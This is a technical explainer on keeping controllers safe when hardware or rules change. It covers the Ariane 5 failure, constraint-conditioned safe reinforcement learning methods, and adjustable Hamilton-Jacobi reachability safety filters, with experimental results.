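Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit that combines gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. It carried two, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. Their design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

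Before launch, the unit has to align itself by working out which direction is down and which is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so it is meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. This gave ground equipment time to regain control without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more and might have outlasted a short launch window. Engineers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

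One result of the alignment calculation, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be at most 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value could not get that high while the function was running. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, some ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off, the value exceeded the maximum and the conversion failed.

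The specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup unit stopped first. The active unit, running the same software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later. It transmitted diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

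The flight would have survived the number conversion error if the alignment function had stopped at lift-off, or if the units had kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

### Why nobody rechecked the assumption

The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this type of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, although the board found that nobody had fully analysed which values it could reach after lift-off. The source code did not explain the decision, so anyone reading it later would not have learned that the safety of the unprotected conversion depended on Ariane 4's trajectory.

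The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification, where it would have prompted a check. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but did not test it against Ariane 5's countdown and flight path.

Simulations of the complete flight were another opportunity to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead. It argued that the units should already count as fully qualified, that the artificial signals would not be precise enough and that real equipment could not simulate certain failures. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid, but points out that the simulations were meant to test the whole system for its new use. After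 the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The project's attitude to software made such a test seem unnecessary. According to Lions, the project assumed its software was correct until shown to be faulty, whereas the board preferred to assume it was faulty until good methods had shown it to be correct. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, and changing it without need seemed unwise, but those flights were good evidence only for similar trajectories. The backup unit offered no protection either, because it guarded against random hardware faults, whereas a design error affects both units at once.

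The board recommended switching off the alignment function right after lift-off and, more generally, running only the software that the flight needs. Sensors should never stop sending their best available data. Before every mission, engineers should simulate the complete flight with as much real equipment as possible. The board also recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it received, and comparing these assumptions with the restrictions on the equipment's use. Specifications and test requirements should include trajectory data, and the project should give the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code. Some of this has since become a legal matter, because certain product laws now require a new assessment after a modification.

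### Gradual change and sudden change

German engineers discovered their problem before it caused an accident, but the Ariane project discovered its problem only after the rocket failed. A likely reason is that the German rule was public and contained a number. Anyone who knew the installed solar capacity could estimate how much generation the rule would disconnect at once and compare that with the reserve. The Ariane assumption was not written in the code, and the specification left out the data that contradicted it.

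In another respect the Ariane engineers had the easier task. A new rocket is an obvious occasion to review old software, and they did hold extensive reviews, though without the information they needed. The German inverters stayed the same while the fleet around them grew, so there was no obvious time for a review. A rule whose safety depends on scale needs a review trigger set in advance. The 50.2 Hz rule could have required a review once the plants following it totaled, say, 1 GW, a third of the reserve.

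### Unrecorded assumptions in learned controllers

A learned controller depends on the range of situations in its training, much as the software reused on Ariane 5 depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. A shuttle's policy trained only with brakes that deliver 8 m/s² depends on those brakes, even if no one has documented this. If a workshop later fits weaker brakes, the policy will still return an action for every state. A neural network outside its training range normally produces no error, whereas the failed conversion on Ariane 5 produced an explicit one, although the response to it was disastrous.

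Assumptions are also harder to find in a neural network. The Ariane engineers could examine each risky operation in the code and arrive at a list of seven variables. A neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions, and engineers can't tell which of them concern the brakes. Searching the weights for implicit assumptions, as the board recommended for code, is therefore mostly impractical. Engineers can more easily document the training, including the simulator's settings, the hardware it represented and the range of values each sensor produced. They can then compare any replacement part with this record.

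Software can do part of the comparison during operation, for instance by raising an alarm when a reading leaves its training range. An alarm set to Ariane 4's range of horizontal velocities would have gone off on Ariane 5. But this kind of alarm misses familiar readings in unfamiliar combinations, and there are too many combinations to cover in training. Ten inputs, each divided into ten bands, have ten billion possible combinations. The alarm would also have missed the German problem, because the growth of the solar fleet did not change the frequency readings at any one inverter.

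That second weakness matters for any learned controller installed in large numbers. Copies with the same weights choose the same action given the same input. A controller trained in a simulation of a single home battery may learn to start charging the moment the electricity price drops. One battery doing this is harmless, but 100,000 starting together could overload the grid. To reduce this risk, designers can train many copies together in one simulated grid or vary their thresholds, as the German ordinance did. Identical copies are also poor backups for each other against a design error, as the failure of both units on Ariane 5 showed.

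Learned controllers differ from these conventional ones in how they are repaired. A technician could change an inverter's cut-off from 50.2 to 50.45 Hz without changing anything else, but a limit that exists only in a policy's weights has no separate setting to change. Delivering the update can be much faster, though. The German retrofit took years largely because people had to visit the plants, whereas Waymo's school-bus update took less than two weeks. That speed comes from the network connection rather than from learning, and it doesn't shorten the testing that a new policy needs.

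## A policy that takes the limit as an input

A technician can change an inverter's cut-off because it is a separate setting. Researchers have built learned controllers with a similar setting, which helps with the simplest kind of rule change, a new number for a known limit. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a farmer who wants the highest yield while regulators change how much water or nitrogen the farm may use. In a constrained Markov decision process, the nitrogen applied is the cost and the cap is the threshold d.

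Ordinary training fixes one value of d in the weights. If the cap then drops from 100 kg to 80 kg, the policy keeps using up to 100 kg until engineers retrain it. They can't simply vary d during ordinary training either. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu, Guo and colleagues explain that a moving threshold can make the penalty multiplier λ unstable and stop training from converging.

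A conditioned policy, written π(a | s, d), chooses an action a based on both the state s and the limit d. If the operator lowers d from 100 to 80, the policy chooses more cautious actions with the same weights. Two 2023 papers began this line of work, one for controllers that learn by trial and error and one for controllers that learn from recorded data.

### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

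*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the trial-and-error method, CCPO. It collects data at a few thresholds and estimates what would happen at the others.

The part that makes these estimates is versatile value estimation. It predicts the total future reward, and separately the total future cost, of taking action a in state s and then following the policy for threshold d. Each prediction has the form

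$$Q(s,a\mid d)=\psi(s,a)^{\top} z(d).$$

Here ψ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and z is a list of the same length that depends only on the threshold d. The formula multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the training thresholds are 20, 40 and 60, the data determine z only at those three values. But if z changes smoothly with d, the network can estimate z(30) and combine it with ψ, which it has learned from all the data.

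Conditioned variational inference turns the predictions into a policy. For each threshold, including those without any data of their own, it computes improved action probabilities

$$q(a\mid s,d)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid d)-\lambda_d\,Q_c(s,a\mid d)}{\eta_d}\Big).$$

Q_r and Q_c are the predicted reward and cost, λ_d is the weight on cost at threshold d, and η_d controls how strongly q favors the better actions. For each d, the algorithm finds λ_d and η_d by solving a small optimization problem that caps the expected cost at d and keeps q close to the current policy. It then trains the policy network to reproduce q for many thresholds at once, and repeats both steps.

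Suppose the current policy drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a predicted reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and driving slowly a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. With η = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on cost, the scores are 8 and 6.5, so q gives the fast action a probability of 82%, and the expected cost is 3.5. With a weight of 2, the scores are 2 and 5, the probability of driving fast drops to 5%, and the expected cost drops to 1.1. A lower cost threshold therefore leads to a higher weight and slower driving.

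Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated tasks. In the Run tasks, a drone or a four-legged "ant" earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a ball, car or drone earns reward for circling but has to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. They trained with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 and tested on every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70, including ten thresholds not used in training.

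The experiments compared CCPO with two kinds of baseline. One added d to the inputs of a standard algorithm (SAC or DDPG) without CCPO's other components. The other used PPO or TRPO to train a separate policy for each of the three thresholds, then combined their actions linearly. For a threshold of 30, it averaged the actions of the policies for 20 and 40. For 10, the same formula gives 1.5 times the action for 20 minus half the action for 40.

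The table shows the average excess cost at the unseen thresholds. Excess cost is the amount by which the cost exceeded the threshold, or zero if it did not.

| Task | CCPO | d as input, SAC | d as input, DDPG | Mixed policies, PPO | Mixed policies, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.53 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 14.63 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 19.44 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
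| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 12.72 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 22.90 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

CCPO had the lowest excess on three tasks and the second lowest on the other two. On Drone-Circle, mixing PPO policies was slightly safer but earned a reward of 343, compared with CCPO's 626. On Ant-Run, mixing TRPO policies was much safer and its reward was only about 8% lower, so it was arguably the better choice. The failures of SAC and DDPG show that giving a policy the threshold as an input is not enough. Without versatile value estimation, CCPO's excess on Drone-Circle rose from 0.47 to 7.74.

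Doubling the number of training thresholds from three to six reduced the mixing method's excess but left it far above CCPO's. TRPO's average excess over four of the tasks, this time at all thresholds, fell from 16.72 to 12.49, while CCPO's was 0.69 with three training thresholds.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

A farm can't let a controller learn by repeatedly breaking nitrogen limits, but it may have years of records. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns from such records. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicts the next item in a sequence. Each step of a recorded run supplies four items: the reward still to come in that run, the cost still to come, the state and the action. The network learns to predict the action from the other three items and the preceding steps.

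When the controller runs, nobody knows the future totals, so the operator supplies targets instead, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. If the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the next inputs are 78 and 9. CDT therefore receives the remaining budget, whereas CCPO receives the same d at every step.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. If no recorded run had a reward of 80 at a cost of 10 or less, the network has no example of which target to give up. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding relabelled copies of runs to the data. They copy a run with a high reward and a cost within 10, say one with a reward of 60, and label the copy as if its reward were 80. The network learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating one of the best safe runs.

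On five simulated tasks with a threshold of 10, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the threshold. Without the relabelled copies it was 1.54 times, and a plain transformer with a cost target reached 4.42 times. A policy that imitated only the safe runs had a lower cost, 0.39 times the threshold, but its reward was 71 compared with CDT's 83, on a scale where 100 is the best recorded reward.

The researchers then varied the target cost without retraining. Within the range of costs in the data, CDT's actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off, so the policy stayed safe but did not use the extra allowance. Under the same conditions, a simpler imitation policy with the target cost as an input incurred a much higher cost on one task and lost reward on the others.

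But a limit above the highest recorded cost is easy to meet, because the policy can repeat any behaviour in its data. If the limit is below the lowest recorded cost, even repeating the most cautious recorded behaviour can break it.

### Asking for 20, then for 5

Suppose engineers train a conditioned policy at thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, and an operator asks for 20. The policy has training data on both sides of this value. CCPO has a bound on the excess cost that applies here if its assumptions hold. The bound shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows.

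The operator then asks for a threshold of 5, which is outside the range. The bound no longer applies, and the data constrain the prediction less. Yao and colleagues assume that z(d) is close to a polynomial, so the predicted cost of an action is also a polynomial in d. Two cubic curves that agree at 10, 30 and 50 can still differ elsewhere by a multiple of (d − 10)(d − 30)(d − 50), which is 3,000 at d = 20 and −5,625 at d = 5. If the curves differ by 1 unit of cost at d = 20, or 5% of the threshold, they differ by almost 1.9 units at d = 5, or 38% of the threshold.

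The requested threshold may also be impossible to meet. If the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve is 7, no policy can meet a threshold of 5, and the network's output does not indicate this.

A policy trained on recorded data has a similar weakness. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a policy like CDT can miss its targets. The bound is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the share of recorded runs that match the requested reward and cost. If one run in ten matches a request with a cost of 20, the factor is 12. If one in 200 matches a request with a cost of 5, the factor is 202, which makes the guarantee about 17 times weaker. Requesting less reward can help, because cautious runs with a low reward may be more common in the data.

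Tests confirm that tight limits are harder to meet. Chemingui and colleagues ran CDT on 38 simulated tasks. It kept its average cost within the limit on 25 of them when the limits were 40 or 80, depending on the task, but on only 11 when they were 5 or 10. The tests don't show whether the additional failures occurred because the limits were tight or because they were outside the training range. The simplest precaution is to train at limits below any that a regulator is likely to set, and to make the controller reject any limit below the lowest one tested.

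### Improvements since 2023

Most later work uses recorded data and tries to make policies more reliable under tight limits. Chemingui and colleagues' Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS) trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, and gives the limit to neither. At each step, it discards any proposed action whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, exceeds the limit. It then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward or, if none remains, the proposed action with the lowest predicted cost. With a limit of 5 and a cost of 3 so far, it would reject a fast action with a predicted cost of 4 and accept a slow one with 1.5. CAPS met the limits of 5 or 10 on 18 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT.

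Other researchers have kept CDT's adjustable targets and changed the training. Bai and colleagues add a penalty for predicted cost and give more weight to recorded runs that combine high reward with low cost. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) relabels single steps instead of whole runs, so that its policy can combine good parts of different runs. At limits between 10% and 30% of each task's maximum cost, its average cost on eight tasks was 0.67 times the limit, compared with 1.12 times for CDT, with almost the same reward.

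*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far. Its planner generates a sequence of future states and actions all at once, which avoids the build-up of small errors in step-by-step prediction. With a limit of 10, it succeeded on 36 of 38 tasks, compared with 21 for CAPS and 16 for CDT. It also followed a limit that rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during a run. Regulators are at least as likely to lower a limit, and a mid-run cut is harder to handle because the controller may already have exceeded the new limit. The planner also makes only 2.1 decisions per second on a professional graphics card, so a shuttle at 15 m/s would travel about 7 m between decisions.

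Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots and cars. One exception is *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), which uses records of real ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. Its policy takes the remaining budget as an input and learns only from actions that stay within that budget. The policy succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 73% for CAPS, and its rate of close encounters was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships.

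### New kinds of rule and single violations

A threshold input suits a rule that caps a total, such as nitrogen per season or energy per trip. It can't express a ban on spreading nitrogen near rivers, because the cost function measures only the kilograms spread, not their location. It also can't lower the shuttle's speed limit, which is part of the cost function. Designers could make the speed limit an input and vary it during training, but this works only for amendments they foresee. Any other new cost function needs at least the partial refitting that Girstl and colleagues propose.

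A conditioned policy also shares the constrained model's weakness of limiting only the average cost. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that their method keeps the expected cost within the threshold, provided that the threshold is achievable. But in an environment with chance events, an unlucky step can lead to a state from which even the most cautious policy would exceed the remaining budget. Their method then raises the budget and compensates by lowering it after lucky steps. This keeps the average within the threshold, but a run with enough bad luck can still exceed the original threshold.

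Such runs don't show up in benchmark scores, because a task counts as safe if its mean cost is within the limit. On one task that Brahmanage and Kumar count as safe, the mean cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs can't be negative, some results must have been several times the limit.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a rule that must never be broken needs a threshold of exactly zero. If costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that practically every run has zero cost. An operator could enter d = 0 into a conditioned policy, but this is the tightest possible limit, and Liu, Guo and colleagues report that zero violations are still hard to achieve with CDT. It is better to put such a limit in a safety filter outside the policy, and researchers have begun to give filters adjustable inputs too, including hardware parameters.

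## Safety filters prepared for changes in hardware or constraint

To decide when to intervene, a safety filter needs the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable. When brakes wear or a forbidden zone moves, computing a new tube can take hours. Some researchers therefore compute tubes for many possible conditions before deployment, so the filter can look up the one that matches the current condition.

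### How Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a tube

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard method for computing a tube when engineers can describe the machine's motion with equations. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller steers away from failure and a disturbance, such as wind, pushes towards it. The engineers set a limit on the disturbance's strength, and the method computes the tube for the worst disturbance within that limit.

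The calculation starts from a function l(x) that gives the distance from state x to the failure set, with negative values inside the set. The result is a value function V(x), which gives the closest approach to failure within a chosen period under the best control and the worst disturbance. The method works backwards from the end of that period. With no steps left, the closest approach is just the present distance, so V₀(x) = l(x). Each earlier step then follows from the one after it:

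$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\;\max_u \min_d V_k(x')\Big\}.$$

Here x′ is the state that follows x under control u and disturbance d. The outer minimum ensures that a failure at any time counts, so a car that drives through an obstacle doesn't count as safe when it reaches the far side. The states with a negative value at the end of the calculation make up the tube.

Suppose a boat is x metres upstream of a waterfall, and a tug will reach it in five seconds. Each second, the engine can push the boat up to 1 m upstream and the current can carry it up to 3 m downstream. Then V₀ = x, V₁ = x + 1 − 3 = x − 2, and after five steps V₅ = x − 10. A boat at 12 m has a value of 2, so at full power it will stay at least 2 m from the edge. A boat at 9 m has a value of −1, so it is inside the tube.

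A filter can leave the policy's actions unchanged while the value is well above zero. When a proposed action would bring the value down to zero, the filter substitutes the best control from the calculation, which for the boat is full power upstream. If the engine loses half its power, the value becomes x − 12.5. The boat at 12 m now has a value of −0.5, but a filter that still uses x − 10 will classify it as safe.

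### Why recomputing the tube is slow

For most machines, the value function has no simple formula like x − 10, so a computer has to store it on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 51 points per variable, three variables need about 133,000 grid points and four need about 6.8 million. Engineers have usually computed the tube once, over minutes or hours, and loaded it into the machine as a fixed table.

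Faster software has begun to change this for small problems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes a three-variable tube for two vehicles in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable tube takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid with 31 points per variable, but 222 milliseconds with 51, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. At that resolution and the same speed per grid point, a car model with eight variables would take about 17 days, and its grid would hold 46 trillion values. Weekly and Bayen leave testing the recomputed tubes in a safety filter to future work.

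Another option is to correct the old value function instead of starting again. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) does this with updates that can concentrate on the regions that need them. On ground robots and quadcopters, the method was fast enough to adapt to new obstacles and to wind. After a sudden change, however, the old values may mark unsafe states as safe until the updates correct them, and the method gives no guarantee for that interval.

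### One network for a whole family of tubes

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) do the heavy calculation before deployment. They treat each quantity that may change, such as steering authority or wind strength, as an extra state variable that does not change on its own. The value function then depends on both the state x and the parameter β. For the boat, where β is the engine's push in metres per second, it would be V₅(x; β) = x − 5(3 − β). Setting β to 1 gives the tube for the healthy engine, and 0.5 gives the tube for the damaged one.

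Extra variables would make a grid even larger, so Borquez and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the value function. The training program draws random states, times and parameters. It penalises any difference between the network's value and the distance l at the end of the period, and any failure to satisfy the continuous-time version of the equation above at all other times. For a problem with three state variables and one parameter, training took 75 minutes on one graphics card, hardly longer than for a single fixed parameter. During operation, changing the tube requires only a new value of β.

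The parameter can also describe the constraint. In one simulation, a rocket has to land on a floating platform that drifts sideways, and β is the platform's position. The rocket landed on the platform when the filter received the new positions, but missed it when the filter assumed the original position. Another example has three vehicles, with nine state variables in total and three adjustable safety distances between them, which makes 12 inputs, too many for a grid to handle.

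However, the network only approximates the tube, and Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for it. Other researchers have developed statistical checks for learned tubes, but these usually apply to one fixed set of conditions.

### A simulated engine failure

Borquez and colleagues' main example has two simulated vehicles, each travelling at 0.75 m/s. The evader is heading north, and the pursuer tries to come within 0.25 m of it, which counts as a collision. The evader can turn at up to 5 radians per second (rad/s) and the pursuer at up to 3 rad/s. Dividing speed by turning rate gives the radius of the tightest turn, 0.15 m for the evader and 0.25 m for the pursuer. Then the evader's engine partly fails, and its turning limit drops to 2.5 rad/s until it is repaired. The radius of its tightest turn rises to 0.30 m, so the pursuer can now turn more tightly than the evader, and the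 tube is larger.

A filter left at 5 rad/s continues to use the small tube. It treats the evader's position as safe and lets the evader keep heading north. The filter intervenes only when the evader reaches the edge of the small tube. By then the evader can't get away, even after the engine recovers, and the vehicles collide. The updated filter starts evasive action as soon as the limit drops. When the engine recovers, the evader is just outside the normal tube, and it narrowly avoids a collision.

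The failure immediately put the evader inside the new tube, where the best possible pursuer could have forced a collision even with the updated filter if the engine had stayed damaged. The evader escaped because the updated filter used the remaining steering well and the repair came in time.

This weakness comes from computing each tube as if β will never change. The tube for 5 rad/s contains the states from which a vehicle with a working engine can't escape, and the calculation doesn't account for the engine failing a second later. To guarantee safety through a sudden failure, the filter would have to keep the evader outside the 2.5 rad/s tube while the engine still works. It could do this, because a healthy evader can make every turn that a damaged one can. But like the shuttle filter designed for worn brakes from the first day, it would be too cautious most of the time, and it would gain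 nothing from an adjustable parameter.

Gradual wear is easier to handle. If the tube grows by a few millimetres a week, a small margin is enough to keep the vehicle outside it between updates.

### A filter for changing friction on a real car

The example above is a small simulation, but Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a similar filter on a full-size car. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, they trained a network that takes in the eight state variables of a car model, along with the shape of the track, the strength of the disturbance and the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip the road. The filter is meant to keep the car's centre of gravity between the edges of the track.

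The simulations paired the filter with a deliberately reckless driving program that left the track in every trial without the filter. A filter built only for a friction coefficient of 0.92 worked at that value but failed in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6. It also failed in a third of trials at 1.2, although the tyres had more grip than it was built for. The adjustable filter, given the correct coefficient, kept the car on the track in every trial from 0.4 to 2.0. It was at most 2% slower than filters built for each value.

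On a test site, a professional driver then tried to steer the real car out of a marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time the car was moving, and the car stayed inside the corridor in every session. All sessions took place on dry pavement.

### Showing the filter what to avoid

Friction and turning rate are single numbers, but many constraints are hard to express that way. For example, a person might want a robot to sweep sweets off a table without pushing them into a particular corner, and the forbidden corner may later change. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user give the filter an image of the outcome to avoid.

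AnySafe relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. It compares the present situation with the forbidden image by computing the cosine similarity of their latent states, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Raw latent states worked poorly for this comparison because they also encode details irrelevant to the constraint. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small additional network, the failure projector, so that similarity reflects features relevant to the constraint, such as how close together the sweets are in the two images.

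The rest of AnySafe's method resembles the boat calculation, but it uses dissimilarity to the image instead of distance to the waterfall. During training, the program picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the forbidden outcome. The value function takes the image's latent state as an input, so a new image requires no retraining. Unlike the boat calculation, AnySafe averages over the world model's predictions instead of assuming the worst disturbance.

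The designers still have to choose a threshold for when two images are too similar. They collect pairs of images that a person judges to show the same outcome and compute each pair's similarity. They then use conformal calibration to choose a threshold that most of these pairs exceed. With 999 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th-highest similarity. If a new pair comes from the same source as the calibration pairs and the person would also judge its images to show the same outcome, its similarity has at least a 90% probability of reaching the threshold.

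Agrawal and colleagues first tested AnySafe on a simulated car that moves at 1 m/s and must stay 0.5 m away from the position shown in an image. They started 250 runs from truly safe states, so a perfect filter would have succeeded in all of them. AnySafe succeeded in 231. A filter trained on camera images for one fixed position succeeded in 227, so the ability to change the constraint did not reduce safety here. Without the failure projector, AnySafe succeeded in 209. A version that received the car's exact position instead of images succeeded in 247, which suggests that most of AnySafe's failures came from working with images.

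The researchers could also change the safety distance without retraining by adjusting the threshold. When they calibrated it for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

The researchers then tested AnySafe on a real robot arm with a brush, which a person steered by remote control. The world model had learned from 1,300 recorded movements, and the calibration used 4,000 labelled images with a permitted miss rate of 10%. The researchers recorded 30 movements that swept objects towards a forbidden region and replayed them with AnySafe on. The objects came closer than the permitted distance in fewer than 2% of the measurements. The researchers also trained three fixed filters, each for a different region of the table. When the forbidden region lay between two of those regions, AnySafe recognised the danger and none of the fixed filters did.

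The calibration covers only the comparison between two images, not errors in the value function, which predicts whether the robot can still avoid the forbidden outcome. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the calibrated threshold can be applied directly to a perfect value function, but they use an approximation and assume its errors are small. The simulated car shows that such errors can matter. Its threshold allowed a miss rate of only 0.5%, yet 19 of 250 runs from safe states (7.6%) ended in failure.

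### How much old test data counts after a design change

Every tube depends on a model of the machine and a bound on the disturbance, and engineers usually check both against test data. When they change the machine, they have to decide how much the old tests still count. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making that decision and tries it on a car's brake system.

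A reachset-conformant model predicts a range of braking torques for each moment, rather than the single value an ordinary model gives. Engineers calibrate the uncertainty bounds so that the range contains every measurement in the test data. Although these predictions run forward from a known starting state and a tube is calculated backward from failure, such bounds could also supply the worst-case disturbance that the tube calculation needs.

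If a model has p calibrated bounds and n tests, the expected probability that it will contain a new test is at least

$$1-\frac{p}{n+1}.$$

With six bounds, 119 tests are enough for a 95% guarantee. The brake model has six bounds but only six tests, so its guarantee is 14%, and Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests. The formula also assumes that the new test is run under the same conditions as the old ones, which is no longer true after a design change.

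For that case, the method uses a trust factor λ between 0 and 1. Engineers recalibrate the uncertainty bounds on the new tests, but no bound may fall below λ times its old value. At λ = 1 the bounds can only stay the same or grow, and at λ = 0 they depend only on the new tests.

The researchers tried this after doubling the gain of the brake's pressure controller, which makes it react twice as strongly to a pressure error. They ran one new test, and for part of it the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. They chose λ = 0.99 because a single test is too little to replace the old data and they did not expect the change to reduce the uncertainty much. The update raised the bound on the pressure response from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque from 0.27 to 0.73. The new range contained all the data from the test.

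Choosing λ is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't extend the old statistical guarantee to the changed brake. With one new test and six bounds, the formula gives a negative number, which means there is no guarantee. A λ as high as 0.99 also makes the model slow to forget. Even if every later update reduced a bound as far as the rule allows, halving the bound would take 69 updates.

Before any new tests have been run, Lützow and colleagues recommend widening the bounds by a margin based on engineering judgement and repeating the safety analysis with the wider range. If the range still avoids the unsafe region, the engineers have a cautious first assessment, but again no statistical guarantee. The margin is hard to choose. For the brake, the bound on the pressure response grew by about 32% and the bound on the torque by 170%, so adding 50% to both would have been enough for the pressure response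 but far too little for the torque.

Engineers can also reduce retesting by modelling each component separately. In the brake system, one model predicts the pressure from the command, and another, the friction model, predicts the torque from the pressure. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each model's range contains the behaviour of its own component, the combined range contains the behaviour of the whole system. After replacing the hydraulic unit, engineers could recalibrate the pressure model and keep the friction model, as long as the new unit produces pressures like those in the friction tests. But the combined range is wider than one calibrated for the whole brake, so the analysis may reject a safe design.

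### When the new parameter is late, wrong or out of range

Someone still has to supply an adjustable filter with a new constraint, and the filter can't check whether that person chose the right image or number. A new hardware parameter usually comes from software that reads the machine's sensors. In the engine-failure simulation, the filter receives the new turning limit at the moment of failure, which is the best case. The filter that stays at 5 rad/s shows the worst case, in which the new value never arrives.

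Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* that many studies of drones with a failed rotor assume the failure has already been detected, but detection takes time. If it takes too long, the drone may continue under its original control scheme until it can no longer recover. Their system checks for failures 200 times a second, using the rotor speeds and the drone's estimated motion, and passes the result to both the controller and the route planner. A drone that had lost a rotor flew through cluttered rooms and a forest using this system.

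Sahin and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the friction estimate. In simulation, their car stayed on the track as long as the friction coefficient given to the filter was within about 0.10 of the true one. With a true coefficient of 0.92, the car failed in 40% of trials when the estimate was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. It failed in about 90% when the estimate was off by 0.30 in either direction. With the real car, they tried estimates from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with a coefficient of 0.92, and the car stayed in the corridor each time. They did not test larger errors with the real car.

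A cautious estimate of β can cause an accident. If β only limits what the machine can do, as with the evader's turning rate, an estimate that is too low makes the tube too large, and an exact filter would intervene early but remain safe. But friction also changes how the car responds to a given steering command, so a filter set for too little grip mispredicts the effect of its own corrections. Designers can't make such a filter safe just by always entering a low value.

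A safety filter can consider several values of the coefficient instead of relying on a single estimate. Sahin and colleagues tested a version that computes the value function across a band of 10% on either side of the estimate and uses the lowest result. When the estimate was correct, this kept the car on the track with little loss of speed. At a coefficient of 0.92 on familiar tracks, the average speed was 13.17 m/s instead of 13.27. However, the band must extend at least as far from the estimate as the likely error, and 10% of 0.92 is less than half of the 0.20 error that caused many failures.

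A parameter outside the trained range is a harder problem. The friction filter was trained on coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0, but the coefficient on ice can be close to 0.1. The network would still return a value there, with no evidence that it is right. AnySafe has a similar limitation, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the forbidden image resembles those the world model saw in training. A controller can reject an operator's request for an untested limit, but road conditions change without a request, so it needs a fallback, such as slowing down before the car reaches the ice.

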